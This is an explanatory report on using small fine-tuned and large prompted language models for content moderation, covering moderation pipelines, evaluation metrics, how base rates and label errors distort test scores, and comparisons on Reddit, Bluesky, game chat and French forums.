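# Small and Large Language Models for Content Moderation, and How Far Moderation Can Be Automated

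## How platforms moderate content with machines

Content moderation is deciding whether what people post online breaks a platform's rules or the law, and acting on that decision. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025), a primer for the civil-society group ECNL, quotes the definition in the European Union's Digital Services Act. That definition covers deleting a post, pushing it down the feed, cutting off its advertising income and suspending the account behind it, whether a person or a machine does the work.

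Trained classifiers are the first line of moderation on almost all major platforms, including TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and X, according to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026). People mostly review edge cases and appeals, or label data for the next round of training. A newer tool is the large language model (LLM), a general-purpose text model that takes instructions in plain language and usually has tens of billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Platforms now want to know how much of the remaining human work an LLM can safely take over, and whether a much smaller and cheaper model would do as well.

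### One post, from upload to appeal

A football fan might post a photograph of a referee with the caption "somebody put this man out of his misery". The caption could be a threat, but it is probably a joke.

The platform's software first computes a short digital fingerprint of the photograph, called a hash, and looks it up in a list of hashes of known illegal files. Platforms have long used this method against child sexual abuse material and terrorist propaganda. It is fast and cheap to run, but it finds only files that somebody has already identified, and this photograph is new. The software then applies keyword rules, which compare the caption with a list of banned words and patterns, and finds no match. Both methods are easy to get around. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-as-Prompt*, a paper from the audio company Spotify, that minor alterations to a post were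 enough to defeat the early filters.

A classifier then gives the post a score, say 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 for "violent threat". The platform sets thresholds in advance. It might automatically remove everything above 0.95, leave up everything below 0.10, and send the rest for further review. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes such sorting by confidence or severity as common on the larger social media platforms.

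On a platform that uses an LLM, the caption may now go to that model with the written rule on threats, and the model returns a decision and sometimes an explanation. In this arrangement, called a cascade, a cheap model handles most posts and passes the rest to a more expensive model or a person. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a cascade that the company runs on the output of its own products. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant material, and a slower reasoning model checks it against a detailed policy.

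If the model's confidence is too low, it defers, sending the case to a human reviewer. Deferral works only as well as the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model reports 90 per cent confidence, it is right nine times in ten. An overconfident model is right less often than it reports, so it decides some cases that it should have sent to a reviewer.

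Platforms largely forbid frontline reviewers to use discretion, according to Chakrabarti and colleagues. Chakrabarti and Willner both worked on these problems at Facebook. Policy teams write black-and-white rules so that thousands of reviewers will apply them the same way, and they include instructions on when to escalate. If the reviewer removes the post, the fan can appeal, and on most large platforms a person will look at it again.

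Few platforms use every step. Video services rely heavily on automatic detection of copyrighted or harmful material, while Reddit combines automated tools with volunteer moderators. Platforms nearly always run the cheaper steps first, because they earn very little on any one post. Chakrabarti and colleagues put the price of a large commercial model such as GPT-4o at cents per call. At one cent per call, checking a billion posts a day would cost $10 million a day. They also say that a model must respond within 100 milliseconds to screen posts before they appear. Their own model is advertised at under 200 milliseconds, so it may not meet that limit.

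### Three kinds of model

Encoder classifiers are the oldest of the models now in competition. They are compact models from the family that began with BERT, which Google released in 2018, and they output a label or a score rather than text. The original BERT came in two sizes, with 110 million and 340 million parameters, so a modest computer can run it. To build a moderation classifier, a platform pays people to label thousands of posts according to its guidelines, then trains the model until its outputs match their labels. The model is not given the guidelines, so, as OpenAI explains, it has to infer the policy from what the posts labelled unsafe have in common.

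Changing a rule takes a lot of work when a model has learned it from labelled examples. If the platform decides that jokes about killing referees are now acceptable, it has to rewrite the guidelines, label new examples and retrain the model. Palla and colleagues note that revising the old labels is often impractical, so the training data may reflect two versions of the rule at once.

A fine-tuned small language model (SLM) starts with more knowledge of language than a classifier built from scratch. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on labelled examples of one task. In *SLM-Mod*, a study of 15 Reddit communities, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three open models of roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters, training a separate version for each community on 8,000 comments. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model's parameters unchanged and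 trains a small number of additional ones, keeping computing costs down. A rule change still requires new examples and another round of training, but less training than building a new classifier would.

A prompted large model needs no training for the task. In zero-shot prompting, it works from instructions alone. In few-shot prompting, the instructions also include worked examples. Zhan and colleagues used two or four examples in their few-shot tests. Their large models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose sizes OpenAI has not published, and Command R+, which has 104 billion parameters.

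Including the platform's written rules in the model's instructions is called policy-as-prompt. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) writes it as a formula. The prompt *q* joins an instruction *I*, a policy *P* and the content *C*. The model then estimates the probability that *y* = 1 given *q*, where *y* = 1 means the content violates the policy. In the paper's version, the model returns a label, a probability and its reasoning.

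A platform can edit a rule in its policy text in minutes, but checking that the change worked takes longer. Palla and colleagues warn that switching from paragraphs to bullet points, or altering the punctuation, can change a model's decisions. Mistakes in a single prompt don't average out, as individual mistakes tend to do across thousands of labelled examples. The usual check is to compare the model's decisions with those of human experts, which still requires some labelling. Neumann and colleagues add that the model developer's own instructions take priority over the platform's prompt.

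These types overlap. Chakrabarti and colleagues fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model to follow whatever policy it is given, by training it on the same posts with opposite labels under contradictory policies. Because the correct label depends on the policy, the model has to use the policy text rather than memorise which posts are bad. A platform can then change this small model's rules by editing a document. The effort needed to change a rule therefore depends on what the model learned to do in training, and only loosely on its size.

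"Small" has no fixed meaning. Zhan and colleagues set the limit at 15 billion parameters. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, released in May 2026 by the company where Chakrabarti and Willner work, has 25.2 billion but uses only 3.8 billion at a time. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains 128 sub-networks, and a routing step sends each fragment of text through eight of them. The model runs about as fast as an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model, but the whole network must fit in memory, which takes about 52 gigabytes and a data-centre graphics card. It is therefore small if judged by speed, but not under the 15-billion limit. OpenAI calls its gpt-oss-safeguard models small in comparison with GPT-5, although the larger of the two has 120 billion parameters.

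### Scoring a moderator

Researchers test these models by comparing their decisions with reference labels, which are the decisions treated as correct. These labels usually come from humans, who may have been wrong. For example, a test might contain 100 posts, of which 20 break the rules according to the reference labels, and the model might flag 24.

| | Breaks the rules | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
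| Model flags the post | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Model leaves it up | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, here 16 of 24, or 67 per cent. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of rule-breaking posts that the model flags, here 16 of 20, or 80 per cent. Flagging a harmless joke lowers precision, while missing a threat lowers recall.

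Specificity is the share of acceptable posts that the model leaves alone, here 72 of 80, or 90 per cent. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, here 16 plus 72 out of 100, or 88 per cent. Accuracy is the easiest figure to understand but also the most misleading. A model that flagged nothing would score 80 per cent on these posts while catching no violations.

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. It is their harmonic mean, twice their product divided by their sum, and is 0.73 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a model cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. F1 ignores the 72 acceptable posts that the model correctly left up. It also gives precision and recall equal weight, although a platform may care more about one than the other.

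All these figures depend on the threshold. Raising it makes the model flag fewer posts, so recall falls or stays level while precision usually rises. AUC, the area under the curve, doesn't depend on a single threshold. The curve plots recall against the share of acceptable posts wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen rule-breaking post scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, counting ties as half. The table's 20 rule-breaking and 80 acceptable posts make 1,600 such pairs. If the rule-breaking post scores higher in 1,440 of them and there are no ties, the AUC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5. A high AUC means that the model ranks posts well, but the platform still has to choose a threshold.

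In this example, 20 per cent of all posts break the rules. This share, called the base rate, is far lower on most real platforms, which reduces precision.

### From a one-page checklist to GPT-4

In 2010, Willner and about a dozen Facebook colleagues were deleting posts by hand, using a one-page checklist of forbidden material, according to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* (2024). The site was growing too fast for such a small team to keep up with the spam, pornography and hate speech. The checklist grew into hundreds of pages of rules, and the team grew to thousands of moderators, most of whom worked for outside contractors.

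Trained classifiers spread across the big platforms from about 2016. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, recalls that in 2017 Facebook described its use of artificial intelligence against extremist posts as "fairly recent". A year later Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the ISIS and Al Qaida content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99 per cent before any person saw it. That figure covers only posts that Facebook took down, so it doesn't show how many extremist posts the company missed or how many harmless ones it deleted. In 2020 the pandemic sent human moderators home while social media use surged, and platforms relied more on automation.

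OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022) offered developers free classifiers built on its GPT models, but with a fixed set of categories such as hate and self-harm. *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (August 2023) proposed a larger change, in which GPT-4 labels content according to a written rule. Policy experts write the rule and label a small set of examples, then GPT-4 labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 to explain its labels, look for ambiguity in the wording and revise the rule, repeating the process until they are satisfied. The platform can then use GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model to handle most of the traffic. OpenAI said this process cut the time needed to change a policy from months to hours.

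OpenAI's proposal to use GPT-4 for content moderation was more modest than its reception suggested. The company warned of biases from training and asked for humans to stay in the loop. Just Security reports that, in OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-4 did about as well as lightly trained moderators and worse than experienced ones. Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator* reports that OpenAI said some customers already used GPT-4 for moderation, but that it could not name any.

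Platforms mostly experimented with LLMs at first. Meta said in February 2024 that it had begun testing LLMs trained on its rules, and in April 2025 Wisniak still called the field "largely experimental and unproven". In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download and run with their own policy. The pace picked up in March 2026, when Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI enforcement across its apps over the next few years. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that, by June, Meta planned to automate more than 90 per cent of review for some formats by the end of the year.

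### Who should decide

Hardly anyone now proposes moderating a large platform without automation, but there are four main positions on which part of the system should make most of the decisions.

Supporters of using large models as the main method of moderation, including OpenAI in 2023, argue that a model given the written rules would apply them more consistently than thousands of reviewers who each interpret them slightly differently. The model could also apply a new rule immediately. Human reviewers would see less of the worst material and could spend their time on the difficult cases that show where a policy needs work.

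Zhan et al. and Chakrabarti et al. both argue that a small, specialised model, if well trained, can match or beat a giant one at content moderation for a fraction of the cost. A platform or a volunteer community can run such a model on its own hardware, adapt it to its own norms and afford to check every post.

Some groups, such as ROOST, which develops open safety tools, advocate mixed pipelines that use hash-matching and fast classifiers for most posts and slower models that do more reasoning for the hard ones. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, saying that reasoning over a policy takes too much time and computing power to apply to all content, while dedicated classifiers are quick and sometimes more accurate.

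Those who want people to make the contested decisions still accept machines as helpers. EFF would let machines flag and prioritise posts, but wants humans to interpret context and decide every appeal. Neumann and colleagues argue that an LLM should only assist or supplement human judgement, because users must be able to contest a decision and an LLM cannot be accountable for one.

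## What rare violations and noisy labels do to test scores

Many tests of moderation models contain as many rule-breaking posts as acceptable ones. On a real platform violations are rare, so a model that looks precise in such a test may be wrong about most of the posts it flags. The reference labels also contain mistakes, which can hide a real difference between two models or make the worse one score higher. Simple arithmetic gives the size of both effects.

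### A million Reddit comments

Suppose that a share *b* of all posts breaks the rules (the base rate), and that a model has recall *r* and specificity *s*. The model correctly flags a share *rb* of all posts. It also wrongly flags a share (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*), because 1 − *b* of the posts are acceptable and it makes a mistake on 1 − *s* of those. Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags:

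precision = *rb* / (*rb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*))

The figures for a first example come from the Reddit test by Zhan and colleagues, in which moderators had removed about half of the comments. Their best small model, a fine-tuned Mistral NeMo, had an average recall of 77.7 per cent and an average accuracy of 77.9 per cent. GPT-4o had 44.7 and 65.8 per cent. They did not publish specificity, but it follows from these averages. In a test that is half violations, accuracy is the midpoint between recall and specificity, so specificity is twice the accuracy minus the recall. That gives about 78 per cent for the small model and 87 per cent for GPT-4o. (In one of the 15 communities, removed comments made up only about 40 per cent of the test. Correcting for that lowers GPT-4o's figure by less than a point.)

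The base rate comes from *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022). They estimated that 6.25 per cent of the comments left up in 97 popular Reddit communities in 2016–17 broke norms that nearly all of those communities share, such as the one against personal attacks. Their estimate for December 2020 was 4.28 per cent. Zhan and colleagues round this to 5 per cent. At that rate, a million comments include 50,000 that break the rules and 950,000 that do not.

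| Model | Violations caught | Acceptable comments wrongly flagged | Precision in the balanced test | Precision at a 5% base rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuned Mistral NeMo | 38,850 | about 209,000 | 77.6% | about 16% |
| GPT-4o | 22,350 | about 124,000 | 76.3% | about 15% |
| Command R+ | 11,400 | about 27,000 | 85.5% | about 30% |

A reviewer checking the comments flagged by either the small model or GPT-4o would find one real violation in every six or seven. The small model catches far more violations than GPT-4o but also raises far more false alarms. Their precision is nearly the same because, at a given base rate, precision depends only on the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate, *r*/(1 − *s*), which is about 3.5 for both. The ratio is about 8 for Command R+, so its flags are right twice as often, but it misses more than three-quarters of the violations.

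At the same recall, the small model would need a specificity of about 96 per cent for half of its flags to be right, and about 99.5 per cent for nine in ten to be right.

Even 5 per cent may be too high a base rate for a model that predicts what moderators remove. In the data Park and colleagues used for 2016–17, moderators had removed about 2.8 million comments and about 252.6 million stayed up, so removals were about 1 per cent of the total. At that rate, both the small model and GPT-4o would have a precision of just over 3 per cent.

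### Which scores carry over to a platform

Recall is measured only on posts that break the rules and specificity only on posts that don't, so neither changes as violations become rarer. AUC doesn't either. When Zhan and colleagues cut the share of removed comments to 10, 5 and then 1 per cent, the small model's average AUC on two communities stayed between 0.78 and 0.79. Precision and F1 fall as violations become rarer, and accuracy becomes even more misleading. On the million comments, accuracy would be 78 per cent for the small model and 95 per cent for a model that flagged nothing.

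The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of their automated systems' "accuracy" but doesn't define the word. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue that platforms should report precision and recall, because otherwise a company could choose whichever measure makes it look best. Estimating recall takes a lot of labeling, since people have to find the violations that the system missed, and a random sample contains very few. Wei and colleagues propose using a classifier to divide posts into groups and then sampling from each group, which reduces the number of posts that people must label.

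Two models with nearly the same F1 can also catch very different shares of harmful content when a platform allows few false alarms. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares models that check conversations with AI systems. Its own model and a DeepSeek model have F1 scores of 88.8 and 88.5 per cent on harmful requests. With each model's threshold set to flag at most 5 per cent of safe items, the first catches 78.6 per cent of harmful requests and the second only 46.6 per cent. If 5 per cent of requests were harmful, their precision at these thresholds would be about 45 and 33 per cent.

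High precision is possible when the false-positive rate is very low. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) describes a BERT classifier that catches 98.66 per cent of spam texts and wrongly flags 0.82 per cent of legitimate ones. Its precision is 99.18 per cent on a balanced test and, by the formula, would still be about 86 per cent if 5 per cent of texts were spam. E-mail providers consider a false-positive rate above roughly 0.1 per cent too high for a spam filter, according to *Do You See What I See?* (2022).

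General-purpose language models can be far from such rates. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested them as moderators and found an average false-alarm rate of 32.9 per cent. At that rate, if 5 per cent of items were violations, even a model that caught all of them would have a precision below 14 per cent. Dedicated safety models raised fewer false alarms, but one of them, Llama Guard 3, missed 34.5 per cent of the harmful items, and another, ShieldGemma, missed 50.2 per cent.

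The formula also assumes that a model will have the same recall and specificity on the platform as in the test, which is often too optimistic. For *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues had annotators label 240,000 tweets chosen at random from a single day in September 2022. On average, 0.7 per cent were hateful. They measured publicly available detectors by average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. The detectors averaged 87.2 per cent on short examples written to test known weaknesses, 40 per cent on academic datasets and 9.4 per cent on the random tweets.

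Rarity explains part of that drop, since even random guessing gets a higher average precision when hate speech is more common. Offensive tweets that were not hateful also contributed. There were 2.5 to 19 times as many of them as hateful tweets, depending on the language, and they made up about a third of the 50 tweets that the best detectors rated most hateful. These detectors date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may be better at telling hate speech from ordinary rudeness, but a test with few merely rude posts would not show whether they are.

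### Rarer still on Bluesky

When the target is very rare, even a classifier with an excellent false-positive rate can return mostly false positives. *Language ID in the Wild* (2020), which uses the same precision formula, gives the example of software searching 100 billion web pages for the 10,000 written in a particular language. If the software finds 99 per cent of those pages and wrongly picks only 0.01 per cent of the others, about one in a thousand of the pages it collects will be in the right language.

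Labelled violations on the social network Bluesky are more common than that, but far rarer than removed comments on Reddit. For *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 4,339,221 English text posts, excluding replies. Bluesky's moderation service had labelled 261 of them, or about 1 in 16,600, as "rude", "intolerant" or "threat". A model with 95 per cent recall and 99 per cent specificity would catch 248 of these and flag about 43,400 other posts. Its precision against Bluesky's labels would be about 0.6 per cent.

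Half of the model's flags would match a label only if it wrongly flagged no more than about 1 post in 17,500. An ordinary test is far too small to detect errors that rare. Chou and colleagues, for example, used 786 random unlabelled posts. Even if a model made no mistakes on them, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.38 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), and its precision as low as 1.5 per cent.

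But many of the 43,400 extra flags might be correct. Moderators usually review only posts that somebody has reported or a system has picked out, so a post without a label may still break the rules. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) checked 1,000 random posts and judged 27 unsafe. Bluesky had labelled only six of those. Seventeen of the 27 were of types that people, rather than software, usually label, and none of the 17 had a label.

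If 1.7 per cent of posts really broke these rules, the same model's precision would be about 62 per cent. That is probably too high for the posts Chou and colleagues collected, because the sample Singh and colleagues checked included replies, where 96 per cent of "rude" labels occur, and one of the human-labelled types is sexual artwork. The true precision is probably between 0.6 and 62 per cent. To narrow that range, people would have to label a large random sample of the same kind of posts.

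### Random mistakes in the labels

Unreported violations are one source of wrong reference labels, and annotators' mistakes are another. Suppose that a share *e* of the labels is wrong, at random. With only two possible labels, a model of true accuracy *a* agrees with the reference when both are right and also when both are wrong. Its measured accuracy is therefore:

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If 10 per cent of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect model scores only 90 per cent. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time scores 82 per cent, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time scores 74 per cent, so the real gap of 10 points shrinks to 8. In general, the wrong labels multiply the gap by 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the share of labels that are wrong. The better model still scores higher on average, but a smaller gap is easier to mistake for chance.

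An error rate of 10 per cent is high but not implausible. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3 per cent of labels are wrong across ten popular test sets. Moderation labels are often more subjective than those. When two of the researchers in Chou and colleagues' study labelled posts for rudeness, their agreement with each other and with Bluesky's moderators ranged from 83 to 92 per cent. If the researchers and moderators all made independent mistakes at the same rate, that rate would be between 4 and 9 per cent.

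Random labelling errors lower measured recall much more when violations are rare. If 10 per cent of the labels on the million Reddit comments were wrong, 95,000 acceptable comments would be labelled as violations and 5,000 violations as acceptable. About two-thirds of the 140,000 comments labelled as violations would actually be acceptable, and a perfect model would appear to have a recall of 32 per cent. Even with 1 per cent of labels wrong, its recall would appear to be 84 per cent.

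### Mistakes that follow a pattern

People rarely mislabel posts at random. They may, for example, miss an unfamiliar slur or treat every swear word as abuse. A model trained on such labels can learn to make the same mistakes, which raises its test score if the test labels contain them too.

Suppose that 10 per cent of the labels in both the training and test data are wrong in the same consistent way. A trained model copies all of these mistakes and is right on 85 per cent of the correctly labelled posts. It scores 86.5 per cent on the test, although its true accuracy is 76.5 per cent. A prompted model that has never seen the labels is right on 90 per cent of both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled posts. It scores only 82 per cent, because its correct answers on mislabelled posts are counted as errors. The trained model therefore scores 4.5 points higher even though its true accuracy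 is 13.5 points lower.

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, found this effect in an experiment on labelling the parts of speech in tweets. They replaced up to 20 per cent of the correct labels with wrong ones, then trained a model on each version. With random errors, the model's performance on the correct labels stayed high. With errors taken from real annotators' disagreements, its performance on the correct labels fell as they added more errors, while its measured performance rose.

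*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) found many annotation errors in a test set of toxic tweets. The paper prints three of them, and in all three a model trained on the easiest examples had agreed with the wrong label.

The Reddit comparison may have the same problem. Zhan and colleagues' small models had learned from removal decisions in the same communities that supplied the test labels, while the prompted models had not. Park and colleagues estimate that moderators in 2016–17 removed only 4.86 per cent of the comments that broke shared norms. They removed 34.5 per cent of links to pornography but only 4.3 per cent of inflammatory political comments. A model trained on these decisions can learn that inflammatory political comments usually stay up. If a prompted model flags one that moderators left up, the flag is counted as a false positive.

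Correcting for missed violations would not improve the precision figures much. If 6.25 per cent of the "acceptable" comments in the test were really violations, and each model flagged them as often as it flagged removed comments, precision at a 5 per cent base rate would rise to only about 18 per cent for both the small model and GPT-4o. Moderators also leave some comments up on purpose, because some communities allow things that most others forbid. A model that leaves those comments alone is following local practice, though it may also have learned some of the moderators' oversights.

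## Small trained models against large prompted models on moderators' decisions

Zhan and colleagues compared small models trained on the past decisions of Reddit's volunteer moderators with much larger models given only the community's rules. The small models were clearly better at predicting what the moderators would remove. Without that training, however, they would have done worse than GPT-4o, and large models have done much better on other platforms than they did on Reddit.

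### Fifteen Reddit communities

The comments come from a public dataset of what moderators removed between May 2016 and February 2017. Zhan and colleagues took 10,000 comments, half of them removed, from each of 15 popular communities and held back 2,000 per community for the test. Each model received a comment, the one before it and the community's rules, and had to say whether the comment was undesirable by answering "True" or "False".

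On average, Mistral NeMo, the best of the small models, agreed with the moderators about 12 percentage points more often than GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini did as well as GPT-4o, and Command R+ scored 60.5 per cent. The best small model beat the best large one in all 15 communities, but the margin varied widely.

| Accuracy (%) | Mistral NeMo, untrained | Mistral NeMo, trained | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
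| r/movies | 75.3 | 83.2 | 79.8 |
| r/politics | 65.6 | 79.3 | 74.2 |
| r/changemyview | 67.1 | 91.6 | 76.6 |
| r/AskReddit | 58.2 | 64.9 | 60.2 |
| r/AskHistorians | 51.6 | 76.9 | 59.2 |
| r/askscience | 52.2 | 74.5 | 54.1 |
| Average of all 15 | 61.3 | 77.9 | 65.8 |

On r/askscience, GPT-4o caught 13 per cent of the comments that moderators had removed, while the trained Mistral NeMo caught 76 per cent. On r/AskHistorians the figures were 25 and 77 per cent. Both communities want expert answers, so moderators may remove a polite comment for being a guess or a joke. A model can probably learn to recognise such comments more easily from thousands of examples than from a list of rules.

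The models may have been given the wrong rules. Zhan and colleagues fetched the rules through Reddit's API, which returns the current version, so the models were probably judging comments from 2016 by the rules of 2024. The small models received the same rules but could learn during training to disregard them.

### What the training added

The small models had an advantage because only they had been trained on the moderators' past decisions. Zhan and colleagues also tested them without this training. Llama and Gemma did little better than guessing, but their developers had not trained these versions to follow instructions. Mistral NeMo, which does follow instructions, averaged 61.3 per cent, slightly better than Command R+, which has more than eight times as many parameters, and 4.5 points below GPT-4o. Training on 8,000 local examples then added almost 17 points, so on this task it made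 far more difference than the size of the model.

Adding a few examples to the prompt did not substitute for training. In the five communities where the large models had done best, Zhan and colleagues added two or four randomly chosen comments with the moderators' decisions. GPT-4o's accuracy rose or fell by less than two points. GPT-4o-mini got worse in all five communities, by as much as 12 points. Command R+ gained between 2 and 7 points but still trailed the trained models. However, four comments are a very small sample of what a community removes, and a prompt can hold hundreds.

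A fairer test of size would be to train a large model on the same 8,000 comments. Zhan and colleagues did not try this because they consider it far too expensive for volunteer moderators. Their result is therefore a good guide for a community choosing between a small model it can afford to train and a large one it can only prompt, but it is weak evidence that small models are better at moderation in general.

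### Removal or triage

Zhan and colleagues recommend large models for removing comments automatically, because these models flag fewer comments and are more often right when they do. They recommend small models for triage, in which a moderator checks each flag, because small models catch more of the comments that break the rules.

The evidence for this advice is weak. The large models' advantage in precision comes mainly from Command R+. GPT-4o was less precise than the trained Mistral NeMo in nine of the 15 communities. High precision with low recall also seems to come from a lack of training rather than from size. Before training, Mistral NeMo had an average precision of about 82 per cent and a recall of 27 per cent, close to Command R+'s 86 and 23 per cent. Even Command R+ would be unsafe for automatic removal, because about seven in ten of its flags would be wrong at a 5 per cent base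 rate.

A community could also make a small model more cautious by raising its threshold for a flag. Estimating how well that would work requires the model's scores, but the study seems to have used only the "True" and "False" answers. The paper does give an AUC, which should cover every threshold, but it seems to have been calculated from those answers too. In the tests with fewer removals, on r/changemyview and r/AskReddit, the AUC averaged 0.78 to 0.79 for Mistral NeMo and 0.68 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, almost identical to their average accuracy on the same communities in the balanced test (0.78 and 0.68).

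That would happen if the researchers calculated the AUC from yes-or-no answers. The curve then has only one point between its two ends, and the area under it is the average of recall and specificity, which is also the accuracy on a balanced test. The result on skewed data would therefore have to be about the same, so it probably adds no new evidence.

Zhan and colleagues also examined the models' mistakes on r/changemyview, a debating forum. The small models were too quick to remove short comments. For example, one user jokingly replied "Very succinctly stated" to a comment of more than 300 words, and a small model flagged the reply, but none of the three large models did. The large models more often missed short comments that did break the rules. For a comment of median length, 19 words, the researchers put the chance of a false alarm at about 0.6 for the small models and 0.4 for GPT-4o.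 These are presumably shares of each model's mistakes, since the small models classified 91 per cent of the comments correctly overall.

The small models also missed rule-breaking comments about wars, political controversies and gender that the large models caught. In other cases the moderators probably made the mistake. The small models flagged comments such as "!delta rip", which moderators had left up despite having removed nearly identical comments in the training data.

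### Communities with no past decisions

A new community has no record of removals to train on, so it would have to use a model trained for another community. Zhan and colleagues tested each small model on the 14 communities it had not been trained for. The models from r/changemyview, r/nba and r/movies did best, averaging 65 to 68 per cent on the other communities. That is about the same as GPT-4o, so the small models lose most of their advantage outside the communities they were trained for.

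In the three communities the paper examines more closely, borrowed models averaged 63.7 per cent against GPT-4o's 72.5 on r/IAmA, 58 against 54.1 on r/askscience, and 68.6 against 79.8 on r/movies. The borrowed models were at a disadvantage because their prompts contained the rules of their home community. The best borrowed model matched or beat GPT-4o in all three, but the researchers identified it from the test results, whereas a new community would have to choose a model in advance.

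They found no reliable way to do so. They checked whether accuracy rose with the relative size of the two communities, or with the similarity of their descriptions or rules. Only 4 of the 135 correlations were statistically significant, fewer than the seven or so expected by chance. A community's own model is also not always the best one. On r/AskReddit, the Llama and Gemma models trained on the community's own comments did worse than those from ten other communities.

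### Larger models and later releases

An earlier study also found little benefit from size. In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) tested several models on 10,000 comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, half of which people had rated as toxic. GPT-3 had an F1 score of 0.72, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both had 0.75. Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored 0.64 at most. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may have stopped improving with size on this task.

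The labels may limit the scores more than the models do. When two raters reviewed 100 of GPT-4's false alarms, they sided with GPT-4 in 28. The Reddit results are still consistent with the toxicity results. In the tests by Zhan and colleagues, GPT-4o averaged only 3.4 points more than GPT-3.5's 62.4 per cent.

Both teams also found that a new release of the same model can behave quite differently. Between March and June 2023, GPT-3.5's median recall across 95 Reddit communities fell from 63 to 40 per cent, while its precision rose from 75 to 83 per cent. Between May and August 2024, GPT-4o's recall fell from 55.7 to 44.7 per cent, while its precision rose from 73.6 to 76.3 per cent. The August release missed 2,166 of the comments that the May release had handled correctly, or about a tenth. A community that runs an open model on its own hardware can avoid such changes by not updating it.

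Kumar and colleagues then tested GPT-3.5 on new comments from 62 communities in late 2023, when moderators were removing about 2 per cent of comments. Its recall fell from 43 per cent in the balanced test to 29 per cent. Its precision fell from 83 to 6.2 per cent, largely because removals were much rarer.

Many of the apparent false alarms may have been correct. In the balanced data from r/worldnews, two raters agreed with GPT-3.5 on 48 per cent of the comments it had flagged but moderators had kept. If the same were true of the live comments, precision would be about 51 per cent rather than 6 per cent. Kumar and colleagues also cite a trial of Crossmod, an earlier moderation tool, in which Reddit moderators said they would have removed 95 per cent of the flagged comments that had stayed up.

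Missing context caused many of the real errors. When Kumar and colleagues added the parent comment to the prompt, GPT-3.5 corrected 40 per cent of its false alarms but only 6 per cent of its misses. They retested only the comments it had got wrong, so the test does not show how many correct decisions the extra context would have turned into errors.

### Game chat, French forums and Singlish

Newer comparisons outside Reddit have produced closer results. In *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats*, Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen (2025) tested models on messages from the online game Dota 2. After training, DistilBERT, an encoder with 66 million parameters, classified 94.3 per cent of 654 messages correctly. GPT-4 classified 91 per cent correctly, but they tested it on only 100 messages to save money.

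GPT-4 was tested on so few messages that its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 84 to 95 per cent, and the study therefore does not show which model is better. The two tests also differed in difficulty, since about 45 per cent of the messages in DistilBERT's test were toxic, compared with 32 per cent in GPT-4's. On a second "sample set", which the paper does not explain, DistilBERT scored only 80 per cent. Training on game chat did not guarantee high accuracy either. DialoGPT, which is five times the size of DistilBERT, reached only 67.4 per cent.

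For French, Delaval, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TOXIFRENCH*, trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on comments from a video-game forum. It scored 86.5 per cent on a balanced test of 1,388 comments. Without such training, GPT-4o scored 84.4 per cent and GPT-4o-mini 87 per cent. CamemBERT, an encoder trained on the same data as Qwen3-4B, scored 81 per cent.

GPT-4o-mini may have had an advantage, because it supplied the "not toxic" label for about 90 per cent of the dataset. Delaval and colleagues argue that this did not matter, because people who checked a sample of those labels agreed with them. In any case, their two annotators agreed on only about 90 per cent of comments, so differences of two or three points between models mean little.

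The first attempt at training made Qwen3-4B worse. Only 4 per cent of the training comments were toxic, and the model learned to let most toxic comments through, so its accuracy fell from 77 to 62 per cent. Showing it toxic comments more often during training raised accuracy to 82 per cent. Making the final answer count for more than the written reasoning before it added another three points, and training on pairs of better and worse responses added one more. A Reddit community that trained a model on its raw stream of comments, with few removals, could have the same problem.

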